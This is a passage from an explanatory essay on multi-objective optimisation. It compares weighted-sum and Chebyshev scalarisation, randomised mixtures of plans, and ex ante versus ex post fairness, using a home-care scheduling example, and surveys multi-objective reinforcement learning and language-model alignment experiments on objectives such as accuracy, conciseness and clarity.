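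The defence fails if the company judges welfare by its worst-served district. A single district running B brings the lowest welfare down to 40, so the company might as well run B everywhere. To raise the lowest welfare to 55, every district must run C or D, and C is more efficient. The front is again B, C and D, with the same dent, and adding districts does not make the dent shallower.

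## Does mixing or alternating plans make up for the missing compromises?

A company that can't reach C with weights may not need C. It could run B in some weeks and D in others, or choose between them at random each week. A defender of weighted sums can therefore admit that fronts have dents but deny that the dents make anyone worse off. Over many weeks, a mixture of B and D averages out as follows.

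| Share of weeks under B | Average efficiency | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 65 | 65 |
| 70% | 75 | 55 |
| 80% | 80 | 50 |

C scores 60 on efficiency and 55 on welfare. Any mix with between 40% and 70% B beats C on at least one score and is no worse on the other. A mix with 80% B meets an average welfare floor of 50 with an efficiency of 80, which closes the duality gap left by C.

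### Why mixtures have no dents

Suppose the company draws plan k with probability pₖ. The expected outcome is then the average of the plans' outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. The company can also choose between two such lotteries at random, and varying the odds of that choice produces every expected outcome on the straight line between theirs. The set of expected outcomes is therefore convex, so every Pareto optimal outcome in it maximises some weighted sum, by a theorem that Che and colleagues call well known.

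The company has to mix the right plans. An equal mixture of A and D averages (70, 50), while a mixture of 60% B and 40% D averages (70, 60), which is the same on the first objective and higher on the second. For this reason, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) advises mixing only plans that are neighbours on the outer hull.

Weights can identify B and D as the plans to mix, but not the proportions. With equal weights on the raw scores, B, D and all their mixtures tie, and a slightly different weight selects B or D alone. The company therefore needs a second rule to choose a mixture. A welfare floor of 50 would give 80% B, and the Chebyshev function with equal weights, applied to expected scores, would give 60% B. This weakens the defence of weighted sums, because a manager whose values really are a weighted sum gains nothing by mixing, and only a manager with other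 values, who needs another formula to choose the mixture, would want one.

A fixed rota produces the average exactly if each plan's results are predictable. When carers fall ill or roads close, the company can use David Blackwell's 1956 theorem, which Paxton (2026) explains in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. The company chooses a convex target, such as all averages with an efficiency of at least 75 and a welfare of at least 50. Each week it finds the point in the target nearest to its running average, then picks a plan, at random if necessary, that pushes the average towards that point.

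The running average converges to the target even if an opponent chooses the circumstances, provided that for every half-plane containing the target, the company has a lottery over plans whose expected outcome stays in that half-plane whatever the opponent chooses. After T weeks, the average is guaranteed to be within a distance of the target proportional to 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed distance takes four times as many weeks.

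### Nobody receives the average

With 80% B, the company breaks a weekly welfare floor of 50 in four weeks out of five, while C never breaks it.

The difficulty is greater when the two scores belong to different people. Suppose the columns again measure the well-being of clients in town and in the villages. An even mixture of B and D gives each group an expected score of 65, yet in every week one group has 90 and the other 40. The worst expected score is therefore 65, while the expected value of each week's worst score is only 40. C's worst score is always 55, so C is worse than the mixture on the first measure and better on the second.

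Economists call the two ways of judging a lottery *ex ante* and *ex post*. An ex ante judgement applies the welfare function W to the groups' expected scores, giving W(E[u]). An ex post judgement applies W to the scores in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value, giving E[W(u)]. The earlier welfare functions rate the even mixture as follows.

| Function | C | Even mixture, ex ante | Even mixture, ex post |
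|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 115 | 130 | 130 |
| Nash product | 3,300 | 4,225 | 3,600 |
| Maximin | 55 | 65 | 40 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 (× 1,000) | −34.8 | −30.8 | −36.1 |
| Gini, weight 0.7 on the worse-off | 56.5 | 65 | 55 |

Judged ex ante, the mixture beats C under every function, because both groups do better with (65, 65) than with (60, 55). Judged ex post, no lottery ranks above the better of its outcomes, so anyone who ranks C above both B and D must also rank it above every mixture of them. People who wanted C can therefore accept a mixture as a replacement only if they judge lotteries ex ante.

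The sum is 130 either way, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Myerson (1981) proves a related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, that only utilitarian rules for social choice satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. He interprets the linearity condition in terms of whether society assesses welfare before or after uncertainties are resolved.

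The best argument for judging ex ante is unanimity. If the scores are utilities, both groups prefer the coin toss to C beforehand, so a company that imposes C overrules everyone it claims to serve. The argument for judging ex post is that neither group actually receives its expected score. After the toss, one group is at 40, when the company could have kept everyone at 55 or above.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

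The economist Peter Diamond defended lotteries in a short comment on Harsanyi's theorem, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). He challenged the premise that society's preferences between lotteries should satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

Suppose two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and giving it to either one is equally good for society. Under Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin for it is just as good, because a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* calls this intuition common and says that decision theorists have struggled to accommodate its conflict with Harsanyi's utilitarianism.

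B and D are such a case, because every impartial function ranks them equally. If the company simply announces B, the villages can complain that they never had a chance of D.

In 1983 Peter Hammond, whose equity condition supports leximin, defended the expected-utility approach by arguing that choices should be consistent over time. Suppose the coin selects B. The company can now run B or toss again, and if tossing is always fairer than choosing a plan outright, it should keep tossing forever. A supporter of Diamond can answer that the villages have already had their chance, but this makes the company's choice depend on what has happened as well as on what can still happen, which Hammond's argument rules out. That dependence seems harmless here, because someone who loses a fair draw has no obvious claim to another.

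However, Diamond's objection doesn't show that the toss is better than C. His example has no third option, because the good is indivisible, whereas the company can choose a plan that gives both groups a tolerable score. A manager can consistently rank C above the toss and the toss above B. Suppose she uses maximin and gives weight λ to the ex ante judgement and 1 − λ to the ex post one. The toss then scores 40 + 25λ, against 40 for B and 55 for C. It ranks above B for any λ above zero, as Diamond wanted, but above C only if λ is greater than 0.6.

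### Randomised policies

Software that replans every morning makes a series of linked decisions, which researchers model as a *Markov decision process*. In each state, the software takes an action, which produces rewards and determines the probabilities of the next state. With several objectives, each reward is a vector. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward on each objective, often with later rewards discounted. A *deterministic* policy specifies one action for each situation, while a *stochastic* policy may choose the action at random.

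Stochastic policies make the set of expected returns convex. The simplest way to see this is to draw one of two policies at the start and follow it throughout, which averages their expected returns. Drawing actions along the way can achieve the same thing. Let q(s, a) be how often a policy is expected to take action a in state s. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so averaging the frequencies of two policies averages their expected returns. Some policy always produces the averaged frequencies: in state s, it takes action a with probability

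q(s, a) / (sum of q(s, b) over all actions b).

Mandal and Gan (2023) use this construction in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They note that averaging the two policies' action probabilities directly might not work, because returns aren't linear in those probabilities.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the software needs no memory for this, because policies that look only at the current state can produce every expected return that any policy can. The Pareto front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the polytope's corners correspond to deterministic policies. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K Pareto optimal deterministic policies can maximise any strictly increasing function of the expected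 returns, so the home-care company, which has two objectives, would never have to mix more than two policies.

Weighted sums can therefore find every Pareto optimal policy if the software is allowed to randomise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* credits this result to Lu and colleagues (2022) but still recommends Chebyshev scalarisation, partly because weights sometimes give poor control over which policy is chosen, as in the tie between B, D and their mixtures.

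### Deterministic policies

If the software is not allowed to randomise, weighted sums can again miss Pareto optimal policies, just as they miss C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* constructs an example.

There can be good reasons to forbid randomness. The 2014 survey suggests that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and a home-care client could reasonably object to the person who helps her out of bed being chosen at random.

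A deterministic policy can still alternate over time. The survey adapts an example that D. J. White published in 1982, with one state and three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Each action is Pareto optimal if the software must repeat the same one forever. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Alternating between the first two actions, starting with the first, returns

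(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)),

while repeating the third returns 1/(1 − γ) on each objective. Alternation is better on both objectives when γ is above 0.5. Below that, the second objective waits too long for its first reward.

In the home-care example, a rota that alternates B and D, starting with B, has a discounted average welfare of (40 + 90γ)/(1 + γ). This exceeds C's 55 only if γ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Weekly alternation easily meets this condition, since welfare next week counts nearly as much as welfare this week. But γ can also stand for the chance that a client is still receiving care when the next plan begins. If each plan ran for a year and only 40% of clients remained from one year to the next, today's clients could expect an average welfare of about 54, slightly less than under C, and most of them would leave before D began.

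### Preferences over what actually happens

*AETDICE* (2026) uses the reinforcement learning terms for the ex ante and ex post criteria. The *scalarised expected return* applies a formula to the average return, while the *expected scalarised return* applies the formula to each actual return and then averages the results. The two are equal when the formula is a weighted sum, but they can favour different policies when it is non-linear.

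The ex ante version is usually easier to compute. Mandal and Gan apply maximin, the Gini function and the Nash product to expected returns, and finding the best policy for each is tractable if the planner knows how the environment works. They also prove that the policy with the highest Nash product gives every person at least 1/n of what she would get under the maximin policy, where n is the number of people. The guarantee covers expected returns, so a person's actual return can fall below that share.

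Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose the ex post version because they didn't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair on every run. In their example with two users, one policy returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They measure Nash welfare by the geometric mean, which for two users is the square root of the Nash product. The first policy scores 0.5 on its expected returns but zero on every run, while the second scores almost 0.5 on every run. No weighted sum can select the second policy, because at least one of (1, 0) and (0, 1) always has a weighted sum of 0.5 or more. Allowing randomness therefore doesn't remove the gap for someone who cares about actual returns.

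Fan and colleagues also prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally hard, even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose items arrive one at a time and the software must give each to one of n users, who value the items differently. Finding the best policy is the same problem as dividing indivisible goods to maximise Nash welfare. That problem is NP-hard even to approximate within a certain constant factor, so an efficient algorithm that always gets arbitrarily close to the optimum is unlikely to exist.

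A good policy under this criterion may also need to remember who has received what. In another of their examples, chance first gives one of n users a reward of 1. The software then gives 1 to every user except one, whom it must choose. A policy that remembers who was lucky leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A policy that looks only at the current state has to guess, and is right with probability 1/n. A wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0, so with ten users this policy's expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

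### The test against mixtures

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, adapts standard Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Welfare Q-Learning stores a separate estimate for each user and keeps a running total of the rewards each has received. It then takes the action that maximises the welfare of past and estimated future rewards combined. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

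They compared Welfare Q-Learning with three alternatives over 50 runs, in episodes of 10,000 steps. One used the weighted sum whose weights gave the highest Nash welfare in a grid search. Another cycled between policies that were each best for one objective, at the best switching interval they could find. The third used Welfare Q-Learning's estimates but ignored the running total.

| Environment | Welfare Q-Learning | Mixture | Best weighted sum |
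|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi serving several routes | Highest Nash welfare | Slightly lower | Lowest Nash welfare, highest total reward |
| Gathering gold, gems and swords | Highest Nash welfare | Clearly lower, with a similar total reward | Largely neglected one resource |

In the taxi environment, the driver carries one passenger at a time and earns 30 points for a delivery on any route. No weights produced deliveries on every route, because the weighted sum favoured the shortest ones. The mixture did well by switching every 227 steps, since serving one route for a while and then another is close to the best fair policy.

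The second environment is a grid of 25 squares where resources appear at random and can vanish. A policy that is collecting gold walks past a nearby sword, so alternating between policies wastes opportunities. Reweighting didn't fix the weighted sum either. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords from 10 to 50, the resulting policy collected swords and ignored gems instead.

These results are clear evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against mixing. The mixture combined only the specialists for each objective, which is like mixing A and D without considering B. A mixture of better-chosen policies might have scored higher. The taxi result is also more favourable to mixing than the hardness proof suggests, because the policies alternated within each episode. Switching every 227 steps gives about 44 stretches in 10,000 steps, so every route had several turns before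 the rewards were added up. With a single draw at the start of the episode, the taxi would have followed one route's policy throughout and served the other routes only by chance.

### When the average is good enough

Whether the home-care company can use a mixture instead of C therefore depends on how switching between plans affects each client. The choice has to recur often enough for a client to experience both plans. Weekly rotas recur often enough, but a clinic can't alternate weekly between the town and the villages, and a lottery would fix its site for decades.

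Alternating plans also works only if the harm of a bad week is reversible. A good week may make up for a welfare score of 40 if that score means hurried visits and unfamiliar faces. But if it means missed medication or a fall, the harm carries into the following week, and a score of 90 then doesn't cancel the 40, although averaging the scores assumes it does. The company needs a plan that meets the floor every week for anything it owes its clients every week.

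For a mix of plans to replace a missing compromise, the same people must also experience both plans. Suppose five of ten districts always run B and the other five always run D. The company's averages are (65, 65), but on the original scores half its clients stay at 40 permanently. Rotating the plans between districts leaves the company's averages unchanged and gives every client an average of 65 over time.

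Even then, each plan has to work as well in alternation as it does alone. D's welfare score depends on familiar carers, and a carer who comes only every other week is less familiar. If D's welfare fell to 60 under alternation, the even mixture would average (65, 50), and C would again be the better plan for the clients.

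## Do trained AI systems reach the trade-offs that the theory promises?

The reach theorems assume that the optimiser finds the best plan for any formula it is given. That is easy with five plans in a table, but training is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it improves a policy by trial and error and stops when time runs out.

A trained system can therefore miss a compromise for two reasons. In a failure of reach, the formula never ranks the compromise first, as a weighted sum never ranks C first, and more training does not help. In a failure of optimisation, the formula does rank it first, but training ends somewhere worse. A dominated result is a sign of poor optimisation. If the home-care company puts positive weights on both scores and its software returns E, the choice of weights does not explain this, because C has a higher weighted sum than E whatever those weights are.

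### Ten treasures and a submarine

The two failures are easiest to separate on small tasks whose Pareto fronts are known. In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test for reinforcement learning with several objectives, a submarine moves across a grid to collect one treasure. More valuable treasures are further away, and each step lowers the time score by one point. On the version with a dented front, every treasure except the nearest and the furthest lies in the dent.

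In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared three methods on this version. The first two adapt Q-learning by keeping a separate estimate for each objective. One combines the estimates with a weighted sum, the other with a Chebyshev function. Each run of these methods produces one policy, so Shah and Jeewa trained them with 11 evenly spaced weights. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and keeps a set of undominated returns for each action in each state, so a single run can learn many policies.

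The results are averages over ten trials. The *hypervolume* is the area of all outcomes that the solutions match or dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome.

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Known front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found the nearest and furthest treasures, which are the only supported outcomes. Even a perfect solver would have found no others, so the weighted sum itself, rather than the solver, is entirely responsible for the missing outcomes.

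Pareto Q-learning did better than the table suggests. The solution it missed is a treasure worth 24 that takes 13 steps to reach. Shah and Jeewa discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, which reduces the treasure's value to 6.78 and its time penalty to 7.46. In the standard version of the task, another treasure is worth 16 and takes nine steps, which gives a discounted value of 6.89 and a time penalty of 6.13. The second treasure dominates the first, so the true front has nine solutions, and Pareto Q-learning found them all.

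Chebyshev scalarisation can reach all nine solutions in theory, but the trained programs usually found only the two at the ends and one in between. This is partly because the set of weights is coarse. Even an exact solver with the same 11 weights finds only five solutions if the utopian point is 4 points beyond the best discounted return on each objective. Training accounts for the rest of the gap.

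These losses barely change the hypervolume. The weighted sum's two solutions cover 97% of the area under the whole front. Similarly, removing C from home-care plans A, B, C and D only reduces their hypervolume from 6,000 to 5,700, measured from zero on both scores. A developer who looks only at this measure could easily overlook a missing compromise.

### Why Chebyshev learning goes wrong

Q-learning chooses each action based only on future rewards. This works for a weighted sum, because rewards already earned add the same amount to the score of every option. A Chebyshev score depends on the largest shortfall in total reward across the objectives, so past rewards can change which option is best.

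Suppose the home-care software has already earned 6 points of efficiency and 1 of welfare in the morning. In the afternoon it can add (3, 6) or (4, 4), bringing the day's totals to (9, 7) or (10, 5). The ideal point for the day is (10, 7). With equal weights, the first option is better because its largest shortfall is 1, while the second option's is 2. If the software compares only the afternoon's rewards with the ideal point, the largest shortfalls are 7 and 6, so it chooses the second option.

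Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning avoids this mistake by keeping a running total of past rewards. The programs that Shah and Jeewa tested don't keep such a total. Shah and Jeewa also acknowledge that Chebyshev Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge to a Pareto optimal solution.

They also observed that both scalarised methods found solutions during training and later lost them. They suspect that each formula favours certain regions of the front, but did not test this explanation.

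Their second task, *Four-Room*, shows that a method that can reach more outcomes in theory can still do worse in practice. The program collects shapes of three kinds, each a separate objective, and the true front is unknown. With 64 sets of weights, the weighted sum found 12 undominated solutions and the Chebyshev function found nine, according to the table of results (the text gives 14 and 11). The weighted sum also had a larger hypervolume, at 71.4 against 49. A Chebyshev function can reach every outcome that a weighted sum can select, so its worse result must be due to poor learning or badly placed weights rather than the formula itself. Pareto Q-learning did not help, because there were too many states for its tables.

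### A city with a broken front

Developers of larger systems usually train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated city that divides resources among competing demands. The program adds or removes one unit of production at a time. The designers can choose objectives that produce smooth, dented or broken fronts.

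Their own program used smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. They had dismissed weighted sums as ineffective on non-convex fronts and tried several alternatives, including the ordinary Chebyshev function. They report that the smooth version was the most robust on highly non-convex fronts, but give no figures for that comparison. They also compared the whole program with three other learning algorithms, using five runs of each. The scores below are shares of the best possible hypervolume.

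| Problem | Smooth Chebyshev program | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth front without dents (0) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Oscillating objectives (1a) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Dented, broken front with sparse rewards (1c) | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Five objectives, dented front with sparse rewards (3b) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The program did better than the competing methods on the two hardest problems but still missed about 70% of the hypervolume. Its five runs on problem 1c varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

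Jiang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to sparse rewards. Suppose an objective gives no reward until the city has produced more than five units. It then makes sense to produce either more than five or none, but a network that responds smoothly to the weights may produce three, which earn nothing. On problem 1c, only 54% of the program's solutions were undominated by its other solutions. No choice of positive weights makes a dominated solution optimal under smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, so the dominated 46% are failures of optimisation. Some of the remaining loss may occur because too much smoothing can also put a dent out of reach.

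The users of such a program might not notice that much better plans were available. Jiang and colleagues also measured whether each objective rises when its weight does, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The program scored 0.96 on problem 1c. A manager who raised the weight on welfare would usually see welfare rise, which might persuade her that the software worked.

The design of the network can matter as much as the scalarisation formula. On three large problems with 100 demands and simple objectives, Jiang and colleagues kept smooth Chebyshev scalarisation but replaced a standard network with one built around the links between resources and demands. This raised the hypervolume to between 3.5 and 4.3 times its previous value. But the new network's solutions matched the weights less closely, and its agreement score on the first of these problems fell from 0.86 to 0.67.

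### Language models with several rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless has two ratings for each answer and needs a formula to combine them. The most detailed comparisons of formulas use simpler objectives that a program can check.

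Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematical problems. They rewarded correct final answers, answers shorter than the average of earlier ones, and clear reasoning, which was detected automatically from words such as "first" and "second". They compared three sets of fixed reward weights with weights that changed during training.

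Their main method computes a gradient gᵢ for each objective, which is the direction in which that objective improves fastest. It then multiplies the objective's weight by

exp(c gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₘ)),

where c is a positive constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An objective gains weight if improving it also helps the others, or if it still has a lot of room to improve. In practice, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, which is harder to learn.

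GRPO and REINFORCE in the table are two standard training algorithms. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, half on accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO, a quarter on accuracy | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| GRPO, changing weights | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE, half on accuracy | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
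| REINFORCE, equal weights | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE, a quarter on accuracy | 75.5% | 1,361 | 0.825 |
| REINFORCE, changing weights | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |

With a third algorithm, RLOO, changing the weights gave shorter and clearer answers than any fixed weights, but accuracy was one point lower than with the best fixed weights.

Lu and colleagues motivate their method by pointing out that fixed weights cannot reach non-convex parts of a front, but their results support the explanation that changing the weights helped by improving the optimisation. Under both algorithms in the table, the outcomes of their method dominate those of the fixed weights. Every weighted sum with positive weights gives a dominating outcome a higher score, so if the table shows what the models can do, training with fixed weights failed to maximise its own weighted sum.

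The comparison is approximate. Each figure is an average over several saved versions of a model from one training run, chosen because no other version from that run dominated them. The conciseness reward also changes during training because it depends on the length of earlier answers.

### When one objective declines

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested their own method of combining objectives and nine others, including weighted sums, the smooth Chebyshev function and the changing weights just described. They studied *interference*, in which one objective improves while another falls well below its earlier peak. They counted a fall only if it exceeded both a margin for noise and 15% of the objective's range.

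All ten methods were used to train three small models on the same three kinds of objective: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective harmed each time. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, only the weighted sum caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives together. The choice of model therefore affected the results more than the choice of method.

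Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the model trained on the equally weighted sum. Accuracy fell 6 points from its peak in the single-objective run and 14 points in the joint run, so most of the joint run's decline came from combining the objectives.

Training on the weighted sum may have traded accuracy for shorter and clearer answers, as the weights allowed, so this result is not necessarily a failure of optimisation. Some tests on other tasks showed similar trade-offs. On a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed fell from 57% to 42% as their average length shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

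### How a good answer can lose out

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for what happens in one small training step. Let s be the combined score of an answer and rₘ its score on objective m. The expected value of objective m changes by approximately

η × Cov(rₘ, s),

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance across the model's possible answers, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

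Under this rule, training can make a model worse on one objective even when a single answer is best on every objective. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question. The first is correct but long and unclear, the second is short and clear but wrong, and the third is correct, short and clear. With equal weights on correctness, brevity and clarity, they score 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The model initially gives them with probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%.

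In Lu and Jiang's idealised version of training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of η times its score, then rescales the probabilities. The second answer is common at the start and scores better than the first, so it becomes the most likely, and accuracy falls from 60% to about 11%. The third answer's probability then grows, and accuracy rises towards 100%.

A developer who stopped training at the low point would wrongly conclude that accuracy conflicts with the other objectives. The recovery may also never happen in practice, because training can only reward answers that the model gives. Lu and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt during training. At that rate, an answer with a probability of 0.1% would appear for fewer than 1% of prompts.

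The evidence that this happens in real models is mixed. In a test of instruction following, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts under the weighted sum. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 over the run, while compliance with the instructions rose by 0.19. On the mathematical problems, accuracy fell from 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. The rule covers only one step, so it cannot predict where a long run will end.

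Lu and Jiang try to explain the differences between models by the conditions under which training converges. One condition that favours convergence is that the model already gives the best answer fairly often. This fits the example of the three answers, but they present it only as a possible explanation for the better results with Qwen3.

Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a chosen target. At the highest target they tried, COVER raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy had 74% of the total weight by the end, so part of the gain may come simply from that larger weight. COVER did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries.

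### Constraints and specialised methods

One of the nine existing methods trains with constraints, using Lagrange multipliers that it adjusts during training, as the home-care solver did. On the smaller Qwen2.5 base model, it finished with an accuracy of about 44%, slightly above COVER's 42%. But its answers were three to four times as long, and its accuracy had fallen by at least 10 points from its peak. The smooth Chebyshev function had much the same result, even though it can reach more trade-offs than a weighted sum.

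In Ramirez and colleagues' experiment, adjusting the multiplier worked well for a classifier with one clear target. Lu and Jiang's result suggests that this success may not carry over to language models. A developer who owes users a minimum level of safety would have to measure the finished model's safety, because a constraint in the training formula does not guarantee that the model meets that minimum.

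Four of the other methods come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. They combine the objectives' gradients instead of their rewards, to try to keep one task from crowding out another. Researchers have argued for years over whether such methods are worth the trouble. Kurin and colleagues claimed in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that adding the tasks' losses, with standard techniques to stabilise training, matched or beat the specialised methods.

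A year later, Hu and colleagues gave a theoretical reply in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023). They proved that weighted sums generally cannot reach every point on the front of a simple linear network with too little capacity to fit every task.

In Lu and Jiang's experiments on the Qwen2.5 base model, one specialised method, MGDA, lost 42 points of accuracy from its peak, while the weighted sum lost 14. On Qwen3, the weighted sum was the only method that caused interference, and it lost 20 points. The claim that the weighted sum is as good as any other method therefore no longer holds in general, but more elaborate methods are not reliably better.

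### Has anyone measured a dent?

None of these experiments demonstrates a dent in a language model's front. Lu and colleagues infer one from theory, arguing that the objectives depend on the model's parameters in a non-convex way, which is true of neural networks in general. But a dent is a property of the attainable outcomes, and a non-convex relationship between parameters and outcomes can still produce a front without dents.

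Any dents in the front may be shallow, because a language model chooses its answers partly at random and is therefore a randomised policy. If training could produce every possible distribution of answers, the achievable average rewards would form a convex set and weighted sums could reach the whole front. A real network cannot represent every distribution, so dents remain possible, as Hu and colleagues' proof for simpler networks suggests. A developer could fill a dent by sending each prompt at random to one of two models, although each user would still receive an answer from only one.

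Researchers would need at least three models to demonstrate a dent. The middle one would have to be undominated by any other model they could train, yet worse on every objective than a mixture of the other two. They would have to repeat the training enough times to rule out chance, because the middle model might be badly trained. They would also have to show that good optimisation of a weighted sum never produces it. Observing interference is not enough, because interference means only that performance on an objective declined during training.

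### Fronts with little to choose between

The choice of formula matters less if all the good outcomes are close together. Some of the evidence on language models suggests that they are. Lu and colleagues obtained the following results in a second set of GRPO runs with fixed weights.

| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 83.2% | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.33 | 83.2% | 687 | 0.935 |
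| 0.25 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy did not reduce accuracy. The model with the lowest weight on accuracy was slightly better on all three objectives, which could not happen if training maximised each weighted sum exactly. Differences this small are probably due to chance or imperfect training, and using a different scalarisation formula would have changed little.

Lu and colleagues found further signs of narrow fronts. Training on accuracy alone and on clarity alone changed Qwen3-8B in similar ways. For a Mistral and a Llama model, the front between accuracy and clarity shrank to a single point because clarity quickly approached its maximum. When objectives improve together, a plain weighted sum is a reasonable choice, and a developer would gain more from better training than from a formula that can reach dents in the front.

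Not all fronts are narrow, however. Lu and colleagues also tried Ministral-8B and another Llama model, and found that shorter answers were consistently less accurate and that changing the weights helped little. The weights in the table also cover only a moderate range. When Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on conciseness alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Clarity is easy to combine with accuracy when a model can score well on it by numbering its steps. Results for such objectives are weak evidence of how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

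## Who fixes the compromise, and when?

A company that uses Chebyshev scalarisation can reach plans A, B, C and D, but on any one night its software runs at one setting and returns one plan. The person who enters the setting may never see the other three. How much she controls depends on which settings produce which plans, and the developer largely determines that by choosing the formula and the scales.

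### How many settings lead to each plan

For the home-care company, the two main formulas divide the range of possible weights as follows.

| Plan | Share of weighted-sum settings | Share of Chebyshev settings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11% |
| B | 25% | 33% |
| C | none | 19% |
| D | 50% | 37% |

The Chebyshev function can select C, but only for about a fifth of the settings. A manager who tried efficiency weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 would see D, B and A, and could conclude that there was no option between B and D.

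In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Olaf Frommann examined the same question for four formulas. He used two fronts defined by equations, so that no solver error could affect the results. Restated for maximisation, with both scores running from 0 to 1, the first front is

y = (4/3)(1 − 1/(2 − x)²),

which has no dents. The second is

y = (1 − x)(2 − x)/2,

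where every outcome except the two ends lies in a dent. He tried 99 settings of each formula, from 0.01 to 0.99, and counted how many of the selected outcomes fell into each tenth of the range of x.

Two of the formulas are the weighted sum and the augmented Chebyshev function. The third uses *desirability functions*. It grades each score as 1 minus the squared shortfall from the best value, raises the two grades to the powers α and 1 − α, and multiplies them. The fourth uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a score can be partly desirable, partly tolerable and partly undesirable. The user names a reference compromise, and a score is most tolerable when it matches the reference. If-then rules combine these grades into one number. The key rule in the main test was that an outcome with two tolerable scores is desirable.

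| Formula | Front without dents | Dented front |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Crowded at the ends | The two ends only |
| Augmented Chebyshev | Slightly crowded near the balanced outcome | Nearly the whole front, fairly evenly |
| Desirability | Strongly crowded near the balanced outcome | Crowded near the balanced outcome, never the ends |
| Fuzzy logic | Almost only near the balanced outcome | Nearly the whole front, almost evenly |

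The weighted sum's result on the first front is the most surprising, because weights can reach every outcome there. The slope of the front explains it. Any weight of 0.25 or less on the first score selects the end of the front where that score is worst, and any weight of 0.73 or more selects the other end. By this calculation, 52 of the 99 settings return one of the two extreme outcomes, leaving 47 for all the outcomes in between.

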